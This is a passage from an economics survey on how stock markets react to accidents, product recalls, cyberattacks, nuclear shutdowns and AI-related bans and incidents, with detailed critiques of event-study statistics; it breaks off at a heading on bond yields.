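The expected losses in Europe were also modest. The EU's AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose AI models at 3% of worldwide revenue, which would be about $1 billion for Anthropic. A European ban would cost far more. If Europe accounted for a fifth of Anthropic's value and the report raised the chance of losing it by 10 percentage points, the shares should have fallen 2%. That fall would be impossible to see in a share that can move 11 points between mid-morning and the close.

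## Pooled evidence: event studies of many accidents, recalls and bans

Single cases can reveal only large reactions. Researchers detect smaller ones by pooling, or averaging the abnormal returns of many companies that suffered the same kind of event. If the events are independent, the smallest detectable reaction falls in inverse proportion to the square root of their number. For shares with a volatility of 1.5% a day and a three-day window, it is 5.1% for one event and 0.5% for 100. Pooling also gives the typical size of a reaction. Famous cases don't show this, because people remember them for their unusually large falls.

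The rare outcomes that matter most for the risk of a ban are hard to see in an average. Suppose 2 of every 100 accidents lead to a ban that costs the company 20% of its value, and the other 98 cost nothing. The average loss is 0.4%, which a study of 100 accidents would probably miss. Even if the study detected it, the average would be the same as if every accident had cost 0.4%. Most incidents in the published samples never led to a ban, so the average losses mainly reflect repairs, lawsuits and lost customers.

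### AI incidents

The largest published estimate for AI incidents comes from only five US firms. In *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) found an average short-term cumulative abnormal return (CAR) of −21.04%. Boeing lost about 14% in the three days when regulators around the world grounded its best-selling aircraft, so for the estimate to hold generally, the typical AI incident at a bank would have to hurt its share price about 1.5 times as much.

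Five firms are too few to support that conclusion. Their CARs must add up to about −105 percentage points. If four of them lost 5% each, the fifth lost 85%, and the average of about −21% is far from all five results. A t-test on those five numbers gives a t-statistic of −1.3, but with five observations it would have to be below −2.8 to be significant at the 5% level.

The average would be more convincing if all five firms had lost about 21%, but the firms may have had other problems. Durongkadej and colleagues also find that firms with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and lower operating cash flow than those without. The incidents may have caused this, or the firms may have been struggling already. Shares in struggling firms are volatile. If daily volatility was 5%, the average CAR of five firms over 11 days would have to exceed about 14.5% in either direction to be significant,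 which would make a fall of 21% much less remarkable.

They also report a loss of 0.13% over three days for the financial industry as a whole, which is too small to be good evidence of contagion. If financial shares as a group typically stray from the market by 0.5% a day, the average three-day loss over five events has to exceed about 0.8% to be distinguishable from chance.

Song, Deng and Wang (*Are companies better off with AI?*, 2024) studied a much larger sample of 120 AI service failures at listed companies. They found that these failures lower a company's value, with larger losses at small companies and in recent years. If share prices have a volatility of 2% a day, the sample is large enough to detect an average three-day fall of about 0.6%, and an overall effect of ordinary size should therefore be detectable.

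They also rank the failures by effect on value, with accuracy first, then safety, privacy and fairness. The ranking fits the contrast between the fall in Alphabet's shares after a chatbot's factual error and Meta's flat share price after the news about its chatbots and children. It also suggests that the average reaction has little to do with fear of a ban, because regulators are more likely to ban a product for being dangerous than for being wrong. But the ranking is weaker evidence than the overall effect. If the 120 failures divide evenly into four types, two types must differ by about 1.75 percentage points to be statistically distinguishable.

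No pooled study yet separates AI incidents that led to a ban from those that didn't. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) studies disclosure rather than share prices, but it offers a way to do so. It covers 1,901 AI incidents and uses a language model to read the reports that the companies involved filed with the SEC, the US markets regulator, from the start of each incident until 90 days after it was recorded. The model labels whether a report mentions a consequence, such as a recall, suspension, lawsuit or investigation, or a response, such as a fix or settlement. A researcher could use these labels to compare share prices after suspensions with those after incidents that had no official consequence. The labels would miss any suspension a company did not think important enough to report.

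### Cyberattacks and the correction for biased standard errors

Listed companies suffer cyberattacks much more often than AI incidents, and the attacks seldom lead to a ban. They therefore give a rough idea of what a software failure costs shareholders when the authorities leave the product on the market.

Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, studied 776 cyberattacks on US-listed companies between 2012 and 2022. The companies lost an average of $309 million in market value on the day the news came out and $619 million over three days. Losses were larger after severe attacks and after coverage in influential outlets such as the *Financial Times* and CNN.

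Companies also lost more after their first attack than after later ones. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali suggest that new policies and managers reassure investors after the first attack. Anticipation would produce the same pattern, because investors who know a company is vulnerable should have marked down its shares before the next attack.

Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, covered the same years but reached a more sceptical conclusion. They reduced 106,248 news headlines to 167 incidents at 73 North American companies and measured returns over the window [-1,+1]. The average CAR was −0.74%, close to the −0.77% in the best-known recent study of cyberattacks. Before correction, this result was significant at the 10% level, and the average of −0.78% in a subset of 126 incidents was significant at the 5% level. Neither was significant after correction.

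The correction deals with two assumptions that make the ordinary test's standard error too small. The first is that shares are no more volatile on the day of an attack than on other days. They can move more in both directions that day, because some attacks turn out to be trivial and others ruinous. The second is that each incident is independent evidence. If two technology companies' shares tend to move together, two falls may have one cause.

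The calculation for the 126 incidents goes as follows:

1. Divide each company's abnormal return by that share's normal volatility. A 2% fall then counts for more in a calm share than in a volatile one. The average of these scaled returns, multiplied by the square root of 126, gives a ratio of about −2.9.
2. Measure how closely the companies' abnormal returns move together. The average correlation was only 0.012, but it applies to every pair of incidents. The standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 125 × 0.012), or 1.58, and the ratio shrinks to −1.81.
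3. Measure how widely the scaled returns are spread on the event days. The spread was about 1.75 times its normal size, which reduces the ratio to −1.03, far short of the −1.96 needed for significance.

Celeny and colleagues report the last two ratios, and the −2.9 and the 1.75 follow from their formulas.

The adjustment for correlation is probably too harsh here. Shares move together on the same day, but these 126 incidents happened on dates scattered over almost nine years. The noise in one company's shares around an attack in 2015 is unrelated to the noise in another's in 2021. Without the adjustment, the ratio would be about −1.6, which is still not significant at the 5% level. The wider spread on event days is therefore a better reason for doubt.

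The best estimate is still a fall of about 0.8%, but 167 incidents are too few to distinguish it from noise once the test allows for the extra volatility. A sample of 776 would be much more likely to detect a fall of that size. If the true average and the spread were the same, and the test corrected only for the spread, the test statistic would be roughly between −2.6 and −4, so both studies may be right.

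The studies also differ in how they express the loss, and the dollar figures are easy to misread. Celeny and colleagues put the total loss over 167 incidents at $277 billion. A few very large companies account for most of that, so the average loss was about $1.7 billion per incident while the median was $123 million.

Celeny and colleagues tested ten types of attack, and only data breaches had a significant effect, with an average loss of about 1.3%. One significant result in ten at the 10% level is what chance alone would produce. Better evidence for an effect of data breaches comes from Campbell and colleagues, who found in 2003 that investors reacted to breaches involving confidential data and not to others. In Celeny and colleagues' sample, health companies lost 5.2% on average, but that figure rests on about ten incidents and is not significant. A later version of their paper, Maréchal,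 Celeny and colleagues' *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, concludes that markets price cyber risk "selectively", but such small groups are weak evidence for that.

*Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) covers only attacks that companies considered important enough to report to the SEC under a rule adopted in 2023. Across 54 such reports, shares fell an average of 3.07% between the day before the filing and five trading days after it. Shares of companies worth less than $2 billion fell 7.49% on average, while those of larger companies rose 0.43%.

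These are raw returns, but subtracting the market's usual gain over six days would change them by only about half a percentage point. A more serious flaw is that Block split companies by their market values at the time of the study, so a company may count as small because its shares collapsed after the attack. Song and colleagues also found larger losses at small companies, so small companies probably do lose more. If so, shares of the largest technology companies should fall less than the pooled averages suggest.

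### Air crashes

Air crashes are unexpected and have precise dates. *The Effect of Aviation Disasters on the Stock Market* (Havelaar, 2018), a bachelor's thesis, summarises earlier studies and adds a newer sample. Chance and Ferris (1987) studied 49 crashes and found that the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.2% on the day, with no significant change afterwards. The largest fall was 11.4%. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) found a loss of 0.94% on the day, and Bosch and Eckard (1998) found a loss of 2.7% from the day of the crash to two days later.

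Havelaar's own sample has 36 fatal crashes worldwide between October 2001 and April 2018. The airlines lost about 3.2% over roughly the same period. The larger loss may be due to the mix of countries and airlines, and the estimate from 36 crashes is too imprecise to show that investors had begun to react more strongly.

Investors pay attention to who was at fault. Mitchell and Maloney (1989) found that an airline's share price fell after a crash only when the airline could be blamed, and the cause was usually known within a few days. A general reminder that flying is dangerous would have lowered the price whatever the cause. Share prices may therefore reward safety, because careful airlines seem to lose little from crashes that are not their fault. The finding is also a reason to expect weak reactions in the first days after an AI accident, when it is often unclear whether the model, the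 user or the company that deployed the model was responsible.

Rival airlines' share prices show no clear reaction to a crash on average. Chance and Ferris found none, and neither did Havelaar in the first days after a crash. Bosch and Eckard argue that two opposite effects cancel out. Some passengers become afraid to fly, which hurts every airline (contagion), while others only avoid the airline that crashed, which helps its rivals (competition). They detected both effects by separating rivals that shared routes with the crashed airline from those that didn't.

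The results for aircraft manufacturers are more relevant to bans, since a grounding takes the manufacturer's product out of service. Chance and Ferris found no significant reaction in manufacturers' share prices. Havelaar found none across 67 crashes with at least 50 deaths, or in the smaller group caused by technical failure.

But those crashes happened before the 737 MAX was grounded. If one crash in a sample of 67 had cost the manufacturer 14% of its market value, as the second MAX crash did, and the others had cost nothing, the average loss would be only 0.2%. A study of 67 crashes can detect an average loss only if it is about 0.6% or more. An investor who relied on the average in 2018 would have concluded that crashes don't matter to manufacturers, which was true of nearly all crashes but not of the second MAX crash.

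### Recalls

A recall is milder than a ban because the company usually repairs the product and keeps selling it. The best-known study, Jarrell and Peltzman's *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985), covered drugs and cars. They found that the recalling companies' shareholders lost much more than the direct cost of destroying or repairing the defective products, and that competitors' shareholders lost too. They attributed the excess to damaged reputations. If that is right, a recall causes contagion, because customers or regulators start to doubt the whole industry.

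Later studies of car recalls did not find such large losses. In 1988, Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly re-examined the car recalls that Jarrell and Peltzman had studied and found little evidence of significant losses for either the manufacturers or their rivals. Stephan's *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* covers 201 recalls in the United States between 1980 and 2016. The average cumulative abnormal return was not statistically significant over [-5,+5] or [-2,+2], and recalls during recessions had no greater effect than those during expansions.

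Stephan's result is weaker evidence against a market reaction than it looks. At a volatility of 1.5% a day, a sample of 201 recalls can detect an average five-day fall only if it is at least about 0.46%. For a carmaker worth $40 billion, that is $185 million, which is more than many recalls cost. Investors may therefore have deducted the full expense of every recall without causing a detectable average fall. They may also have deducted it before the recall, since US regulators often open a public investigation months earlier.

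### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 one of the two reactors at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. No earlier accident at a US nuclear plant was comparable. In *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island*, Bowen, Castanias and Daley (1983) note that regulators tightened safety rules afterwards and that companies cancelled several planned plants. Investors had reason to think the accident would affect every company with a reactor, not just the plant's owner.

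After the Three Mile Island accident, Bowen and colleagues found negative abnormal returns across US electricity companies, with larger falls at those most committed to nuclear power. Hill and Schneeweis (1983) used monthly data and found significant losses in the month of the accident and the month after it for companies with nuclear plants, but not for other electricity companies. Most American households had to buy power from their local supplier, so companies without reactors could not win enough customers from those with them to offset much of the contagion.

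Some researchers question the size of these losses. Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1983), in *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, examined whether the accident had changed the shares' beta. If it had, using the old beta would give the wrong normal return. For example, if beta rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the market then falls 5%, the old beta predicts a fall of 2.5% and the new one a fall of 4%. The extra 1.5 percentage points would look like an abnormal loss even if nothing else had happened. *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, published in 1986, allowed for a shift in beta and found no abnormal returns.

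This objection matters most in long event windows, when the market has more time to move. A higher beta also harms shareholders by exposing them to more risk, so the two sides disagree partly about how to classify that harm.

*A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Nuclear Accidents* (Aktar, 2005) provides the best evidence that investors had regulators in mind. Companies with a large nuclear business lost more market value if they were already in trouble with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. After Three Mile Island, companies with reactors near large cities also lost more. An accident at one company's plant made officials more likely to act against other plants they already distrusted, even though it did not make those plants more dangerous. Investors seem to have sold shares in the companies most exposed to a future regulatory order.

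Contagion did not reach every company linked to nuclear power. Davidson and Thornton (1985), in *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Stock Returns*, found no significant loss for the insurance companies that jointly covered nuclear plants. Insurers limit what they owe under each policy and share the cost among many members, so any loss may have been too small to detect.

### Germany's shutdown after Fukushima

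On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and several reactors melted down. Three days later, Germany ordered 7 of its 17 reactors to close immediately for safety checks and suspended a plan to extend the lives of the others. In June, parliament voted to close every reactor by 2022. The German order is the closest historical parallel to a government banning a technology because of an accident in another country.

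*How Policy Changes Affect Shareholder Wealth* (Betzer, Doumet and Rinne, 2011) studied three listed German electricity companies, E.ON, RWE and EnBW. They had no abnormal loss on Friday 11 March, but an average abnormal return of −3.27% on Monday 14 March, when the government made its announcement. The three companies lost €4.4 billion in value that day, while 35 German renewable energy companies gained €1.1 billion, with an average gain of 11.62%. After 20 trading days, the losses had narrowed to €2.1 billion and the gains had grown to €1.9 billion, so the ban had mostly moved value from one group of shareholders to another.

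Betzer and colleagues assume that investors had given the order a probability of practically zero. Daily prices can't confirm this, because the government announced the shutdown at 4.05 p.m., less than an hour and a half before the main German stock exchange closed. By then, investors had had most of Monday to react to the weekend's news of an explosion and a possible meltdown, and to guess what the chancellor, Angela Merkel, would do. Part of the fall may have come before the decision.

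Comparing German companies with those in other countries gives a rough estimate of how much the German order added to the losses. Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer (2012), in *The Effect of the Japan 2011 Disaster on Nuclear and Alternative Energy*, found that abnormal returns on the same Monday were −4.7% for E.ON and RWE, −3.1% for France's EDF and −1.0% for American companies with reactors. They left out EnBW because only about 1% of its shares traded freely, which probably explains why their German figure is larger. The extra German loss was between 1.6 and 3.7 percentage points, and the rest was fear that France and Germany already shared.

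This loss is small for an order that closed almost half of a country's reactors. The companies also owned coal and gas plants, which could earn more once electricity became scarcer. The order also took away a recent gain, because the law extending the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years had come into force only in December 2010. An earlier government had planned to close all the plants in the early 2020s, so investors may have doubted that the extension would survive the next change of government. If so, share prices already reflected part of the ban's effect.

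### When contagion outweighed the competitive effect

Betzer and colleagues also measured how the German order affected electricity companies in neighbouring countries. The table gives average abnormal returns for producers that use nuclear or conventional fuels.

| Country | Government's position in March 2011 | 14 March | Next 20 trading days, including 14 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Closed 7 of 17 reactors | −3.27% | −3.50% |
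| Switzerland | Stopped plans for three new reactors | −3.82% | −15.98% |
| France | Kept its nuclear policy | −2.11% | −5.56% |
| Italy | Had no reactors | +0.22% | −0.92% |
| Austria | Had no reactors | +0.91% | +15.68% |

Contagion outweighed the competitive effect where rivals used the same technology and their own government might act against it. The French president said he hoped to sell electricity to Germany, but French shares fell. Austrian companies could sell to the same market and had no reactors for a government to close, and their shares rose. Ferstl and colleagues similarly found that, within the first week, shares in renewable energy companies in France and Germany rose while shares in companies with reactors fell.

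By this logic, a ban on one AI developer should hurt others that build similar models and answer to the same regulators, and help companies whose products the ban doesn't cover. A close competitor could gain or lose overall, depending on whether officials blamed the banned developer's conduct or the technology itself.

The directions of the effects in the table are more reliable than their sizes. Each country has only a handful of companies, and Betzer and colleagues were surprised that the Swiss loss was so much larger than the German one. Small companies also had some extreme returns, including an abnormal return of 109% for one German solar company on 15 March. The eight German renewable companies in Ferstl and colleagues' sample gained 39.6% on average in the first week, then lost 16.2% over the next four.

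The correction for correlation matters much more here than it did for cyberattacks, because all the companies faced the same news on the same day. Ferstl and colleagues estimate an average correlation of 0.44 between the abnormal returns of the 17 US companies with reactors, so these companies provide only about as much evidence as two independent ones. The nine Japanese companies, with a correlation of 0.72, provide little more evidence than one. A study of an industry-wide ban is therefore almost a single-case study, however many companies it includes. Ferstl and colleagues account for this correlation in their tests, which is partly why the German and French losses over the first week, both above 6%, are significant only at the 10% level.

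### Japan's slower decline

Shares in Japan's nine companies with reactors fell long before the government decided on a new policy. Their abnormal losses were 9.9% in the first week and another 15.3% over the next four weeks. TEPCO, which owned the damaged plant, accounts for much of this. Without it, the losses were 3.0% and 8.9%, and the 8.9% loss is not statistically significant.

The prime minister did not say until 13 July that Japan should reduce and eventually end its dependence on nuclear power. The earlier fall is consistent with investors anticipating tighter rules, but they had other reasons to sell. Aftershocks continued, and on 13 April news broke that the other electricity companies might have to help pay compensation for TEPCO's accident. Such payments would raise their costs whether or not the government closed any reactors.

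### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT after finding that it violated privacy law. The service returned about four weeks later. OpenAI had no listed shares, so *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared listed Italian companies that were more and less exposed to generative AI. The more exposed companies' shares did around 9% worse during the ban.

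A 9% loss is surprisingly large for companies that merely used a four-month-old chatbot. If a company is worth 20 times its yearly profit, losing a month's profit should reduce its value by about 0.4%, and a 9% loss equals almost two years of profit. Investors may have expected the ban to last or to spread to other AI tools. But all the exposed companies went through the same month in the same country, and many were probably in similar industries, so other bad news for those industries would look like an effect of the ban. As with the nuclear companies, there are far fewer independent observations than firms.

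The later journal article, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, uses a better comparison. Bertomeu and colleagues compared Italian financial analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same companies, so news about a company affected both groups. During the ban, the Italian analysts used AI less and issued fewer earnings forecasts. A ban on an AI product can therefore reduce the information available to investors in companies not involved in making it.

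## Market-wide evidence: return premiums, options and bonds

The studies of accidents, recalls and nuclear shutdowns all start after something has gone wrong. Investors can also fear an event that has not happened yet, and their fear should affect prices in three ways. They should pay less for exposed shares, which then earn higher returns as long as the event does not happen. They should pay more for options that protect against a crash. If the event would change the whole economy, as an AI catastrophe or an AI-driven boom would, its prospect should also change the interest rate on government bonds.

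Suppose investors expect one share of each of two companies to be worth 100 in a year, on average. They pay 95 for the first and 94 for the second, because a crackdown on AI would hurt the second company more. The expected return is 5.3% on the first and 6.4% on the second. Researchers can sort hundreds of companies by their exposure to a crackdown and look for this gap in the returns of ordinary months, even if the data include no accident or ban.

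Investors can diversify away the risk of a ban on one developer, so average returns are more likely to reflect fear of a general crackdown.

### A premium for news about AI risk

Yanhui Shen tested whether shares that respond to news about AI risk earn different returns. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, proceeded in five steps:

1. Shen took 387,051 articles that *The Wall Street Journal* published between 2016 and 2025, and kept the 7,787 that contained both an AI term, such as "chatbot", and a risk term, such as "threat".
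2. A statistical method called latent Dirichlet allocation grouped words that tend to appear together into 18 topics. Shen read the 20 most typical articles on each topic and dropped four topics because fewer than five of their articles concerned harm from AI.
3. Shen matched the other 14 topics to the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that divides AI risks into seven domains. A language model converted each topic's main words and each of the catalogue's definitions into numbers that represent their meaning. Shen kept the closest matches and gave the rest zero weight.
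4. For each domain, Shen added up the relevant parts of each day's articles and predicted the total from the day before. The difference between the actual and predicted totals is the day's surprise. Economists call such a series a factor.
5. At the end of each month, Shen estimated each share's beta to these surprises from the previous three months of daily returns, sorted the shares into five groups by beta and compared the groups' returns over the next month.

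The matching produced factors for four domains: privacy and security, misinformation, misuse by malicious people, and social and environmental harm. Only the misinformation factor carried a premium. Between April 2017 and December 2025, the shares with the highest betas on that factor beat those with the lowest by 0.49% to 0.57% a month, or 6% to 7% a year, after adjustment for known patterns in returns. Without that adjustment, the gap was 0.43% a month and not significant. Shen also ran a test on about 3,750 individual shares a month instead of five groups. The misinformation premium was significant in all 30 versions of this test, and the other three factors had no significant premium.

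### What the "misinformation" factor measures

The misinformation factor comes entirely from one topic, whose most typical words include "trump", "president", "tiktok", "election", "policy" and "biden". The matching assigned 36% of this topic to misinformation and divided the rest between misuse and social harm. So the factor is 0.36 times the daily amount of the political topic, and this scaling doesn't affect the test results. The premium is therefore for political news in articles that mention both AI and a risk. Only 11 of the topic's 20 most typical articles concerned harm from AI.

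Shen found higher returns on shares that gain when the factor rises. If the factor rose on frightening news, those shares would work like insurance, and investors should accept lower returns on them. Shen's explanation is that a rise in the factor is good news. Its peaks coincide mostly with news of AI policy, including the passage of the EU's AI Act, a White House executive order on AI and voluntary safety commitments by technology companies. In Shen's view, such news makes the rules clearer. Shares that gain from it do badly when the rules are unclear, so investors want a higher return for holding them. This fits Pástor and Veronesi's theory that investors demand a premium for uncertainty about government policy.

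Shen chose this explanation after seeing the result, and the data don't show that policy news made investors less uncertain. The factor measures the amount of coverage, not its tone, so a burst of articles could just as easily mean that a government had begun a long debate about new rules.

The exposure also fades quickly. When Shen sorted the shares, the gap in beta between the top and bottom groups was 0.092. In the following month, when investors were supposedly earning their reward, the gap was 0.0044, about 5% as large. Most of the original gap was probably chance, because betas estimated from three months of daily returns are imprecise. If investors were being rewarded for bearing this risk, the shares should still have carried it that month.

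The premium was about as large before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as in the whole period, so the later AI boom can't have created it. But this also makes AI a less likely cause, because only 0.31% of the newspaper's articles passed the filter in 2016, compared with 7.7% in 2025. If the newspaper published at a steady rate, that was about 120 articles in 2016. High-technology companies were also no more exposed to the factor than others. The clearest pattern was that exposed companies had faster-growing assets.

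Shen could not test whether investors price the danger of an unsafe AI system. The repository's system safety domain covers models that pursue their own goals, have dangerous capabilities or fail unpredictably, but the matching gave it zero weight in all 14 topics, so Shen had no factor for it. The newspaper did report on such dangers. For example, one article that Shen counted as AI risk was about a "Godfather of AI" who remained concerned about human extinction. But the topic most focused on AI models mixed many kinds of story, and its words were closer to the definitions of misuse (71%) and privacy (29%). Shen had expected system safety to carry no premium, in line with standard theory, because failures so far have mostly affected particular systems and users.

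### Tail risk at companies that use AI

Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, began with a model of how AI incidents affect a company's value. In the model, a company adopts AI to a degree z, between 0 and 1, and manages risks such as data leaks with quality s, also between 0 and 1. Its chance of a serious incident is

p = p₀ + η × z × (1 − s)²

and its average loss from an incident is

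ξ = ξ₀ + ν × (1 − s)

Here p₀ and ξ₀ are the chance and the loss at a perfectly managed company, while η and ν measure how much poor management adds to them. Investors dislike rare large losses, so they demand an extra return

λ = μ × p × ξ²

where μ is the price they put on such risk. The company's value is its expected profit divided by the return that investors require:

V = (π − p × ξ) / (r + λ)

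π is the yearly profit without incidents, and r is the return investors would want if incidents were impossible.

Suppose two companies adopt AI fully, each would earn 10 a year without incidents, and r is 8%. The well-managed company has a 1% chance of an incident that costs 10, and the badly managed one has a 5% chance of an incident that costs 20. If μ is 0.0005, the extra returns are 0.05% and 1%, and the companies are worth 123 and 100. About half of the gap in value comes from expected losses and half from the premium. Because the model squares (1 − s), a company halfway between the two has only a 2% chance of an incident. The worst-managed companies therefore gain most from improving.

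The premium is the model's weak point because it rewards investors for incidents that strike one company at a time, a risk they can diversify away in standard theory. The premium makes more sense if incidents come in clusters, for example because one scandal leads regulators to act against every company that uses the same technology. Ceccarelli and Wang mention enforcement as a possible reason for a high η, but their model has no such clusters.

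### The release of ChatGPT

Ceccarelli and Wang tested the model on the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which they treat as the moment when investors noticed both the promise and the dangers of generative AI. They measured s with environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores from the rating company MSCI. To measure z, they used growth in AI-skilled staff, the share of work that generative AI could do, and the amount of data the company held. They classed the companies above the median on all three measures, about 17% of the total, as highly exposed to AI.

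Over the window [-1,+10], the fifth of companies with the lowest ESG scores had an average abnormal return of −2.9%, compared with about +1.0% for the fifth with the highest. The gap was concentrated among companies with high AI exposure, where low scorers did a further 4.8 percentage points worse. Of the three parts of the ESG score, only the social part explained the pattern. Data privacy ratings had the strongest link to returns, but they covered only 576 companies.

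The scores contain some information about risk. A company that scored one point higher on the 0-to-10 scale was about 1 percentage point less likely to suffer a cyberattack or data breach in 2023 or 2024.

Other news also moved markets in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. The chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, signalled slower interest rate rises on 30 November, inflation figures came out on 13 December, and the Federal Reserve announced its next rate decision on 14 December, the last day of the window. Companies with low scores may respond differently to interest rates. Ceccarelli and Wang control for debt, size, industry and beta, and a test that allows for shares moving together still finds a significant effect. Neither step removes the effect of news that affected low scorers in some other way.

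The gap also opened slowly. Over the [-1,+1] window, the link between scores and returns was not statistically significant and was less than a third of its eventual size. Investors may have learned about the dangers as more people used ChatGPT, but any other cause that built up over those two weeks would produce the same pattern.

In 2023 and 2024, low scorers with high AI exposure beat high scorers with the same exposure by 0.08% to 0.09% a day after adjustment, or about 21% a year. Companies with low AI exposure had no such gap. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret the gap as the premium, but it is too large for the premium to explain most of it. In their model, raising the required return from 8% to 8.4% lowers a company's value by about 5%, close to the extra fall after ChatGPT's release. Raising the required return by 21 percentage points would lower the value by more than two-thirds. Most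 of the gain must have had another cause, such as unexpectedly good news at the 40 or so companies on each side of the comparison. Ceccarelli and Wang say the result is too weak to establish a new kind of priced risk.

### Sam Altman's removal

Ceccarelli and Wang repeated the test for 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board unexpectedly removed Altman as chief executive. Press reports attributed the decision to disagreements over safety and the pace of development. This was a better test in one respect, because the news contained no information about what AI models could do.

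Over the [-1,+2] event window, companies with an ESG score one standard deviation higher did 0.47 percentage points better, and the link was about 3.5 times as strong at companies with high AI exposure. The fifth of companies with the lowest ESG scores did 0.81 points worse than the middle fifth, a difference significant only at the 10% level.

It is unclear why news about OpenAI's board would lower the value of a badly rated retailer or hospital company. Investors may have become more worried about AI harming customers, and may also have worried about losing an important supplier, since OpenAI's staff threatened to resign in large numbers. OpenAI reinstated Altman within five days, and how the same shares moved on his return might help separate these explanations.

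Neither test covers most AI developers. Ceccarelli and Wang wanted to study companies that use AI, so they left out the information sector and professional and technical services, which contain most software and internet companies. The results therefore concern harm from using AI, such as a hospital's chatbot leaking patients' records, and give no direct evidence on whether investors fear a ban on Google's or OpenAI's models. The nearest equivalent for developers would be to score their model testing and security and compare the shares of high and low scorers after a safety incident, but only a few developers have listed shares.

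### The price of crash protection

Detecting a premium in average returns takes years, but option prices respond as soon as investors start to worry. In *The Price of Political Uncertainty*, Kelly, Pástor and Veronesi (2016) studied options around national elections and international summits. Options that spanned the event tended to cost more than comparable ones that did not, particularly when the economy was weak or political uncertainty was high. Investors were therefore paying for protection against decisions they could not predict. This method, like the option method Borochin and colleagues used, needs a known decision date, so it suits few safety bans.

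Ceccarelli and Wang borrowed SlopeD, a measure of downside risk, from this work. An option's implied volatility is the size of the share-price swings that would justify the option's price. Puts that pay out only after a large fall usually have a higher implied volatility than puts with a strike price near the current share price, because investors pay extra to insure against a crash. SlopeD measures how steeply implied volatility rises as the strike price falls further below the share price.

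The calculation uses each put's delta, the change in its price when the share price rises by 1. Delta is about −0.5 for a put with a strike near the current price and −0.1 for one with a strike far below it. If implied volatility is 30% at a delta of −0.5 and 46% at a delta of −0.1, SlopeD is 0.16 / 0.4 = 0.4. The average in Ceccarelli and Wang's sample was 0.41.

Between November and December 2022, the cost of crash protection rose slightly more for companies with low ESG scores. A score one standard deviation lower was associated with an extra rise of about 0.013 in SlopeD, an option-based measure of this cost. That is 3% of the average and significant only at the 10% level. A second measure, based on how far option prices tilt towards large falls, moved in the same direction and was more clearly significant.

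But the rise was no larger at companies with high AI exposure, which weakens the case that AI caused it. Ceccarelli and Wang respond that option data are noisy and cover fewer companies, and that investors may have become more worried about bad outcomes everywhere. In their own model, though, the chance of an incident depends on how far the company has adopted AI, so the rise should differ with AI exposure.

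They also argue that shares fell because investors demanded a higher premium and not because they expected lower profits, since analysts' profit forecasts did not change with ESG scores. But unchanged forecasts don't rule out lower expected profits, because analysts usually forecast the most likely result, and a new 2% chance of disaster lowers the average profit without changing the most likely one.

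### New adopters and established AI companies

Kris Shen's *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* (2025) distinguishes "AI Starters", mostly small companies beginning to invest in AI, from "AI Elites", large companies that already depend on it. In Shen's theory, Starters' shares jump when the technology improves, and investors accept lower average returns for the chance of such a gain. Elites have more to lose from new rules, so investors demand higher returns from them.

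Kris Shen measured companies' AI exposure by the proportion of AI terms in their conference calls with analysts, then compared the stock returns of the most and least exposed tenths from July 2009 to June 2023. With companies weighted by size, the most exposed tenth returned 0.96% more a month. With equal weights it returned 0.32% less, a difference that is not statistically significant. Shen attributes the positive premium to regulatory risk at the Elites.

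Large companies that talked about AI in those years included some of the most successful technology companies in history. Their shares may have done well because profits kept beating expectations, rather than because investors were compensated for regulatory risk. A more direct measure would count only sentences that mention both AI and regulation. Too few companies had such sentences for Kris Shen to sort them into groups, but in a regression that weighted companies equally, those with more such sentences earned lower returns.

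Kris Shen also estimated expected returns from option prices, which avoids relying on past returns that may reflect luck. Among S&P 500 companies, the high-exposure group's expected returns were 0.45% to 0.73% a month higher. But this method calculates a share's expected return from its implied volatility, so volatile technology shares get a high figure whatever the reason for their volatility.

The most relevant result concerns President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, which among other things required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government. Over the next ten trading days, the fifth of companies with the highest AI exposure did 1.84 percentage points worse than the fifth with the lowest. The gap shrank when Kris Shen excluded large companies. The presidential elections of 2016 and 2020 produced no such gap. Investors may therefore see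 even mild safety rules as a cost to established AI companies. But this is one event, and an order to report tests is much weaker than a ban.

President Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 should have helped exposed shares recover, but the effect is hard to measure. Trump had promised the revocation during the campaign, and the DeepSeek crash came a week after it, so a ten-day window would mostly measure the crash.

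### Days when AI shares move together

The economist Susana Campos-Martins has applied a measure of common volatility, or COVOL, to the shares of AI companies. It identifies days when many shares make unusually large moves at once, after removing the effect of the wider market, including shocks such as the COVID-19 pandemic. The direction doesn't matter, so a day when half the shares jump and half collapse counts as much as a day when all of them fall.

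The largest AI shocks coincided with acquisitions, product launches and changes in regulation. This is evidence that regulation can affect AI companies as a group, and standard theory requires such a shared effect for a risk premium. But COVOL measures how strongly shares respond to news, so it can't show whether investors had allowed for that news beforehand. It also doesn't distinguish good news, such as a welcome product launch, from bad news, such as a ban. Matching the largest shocks to events afterwards carries the same risk as picking incidents after seeing the prices.

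### Bond yields and transformative AI

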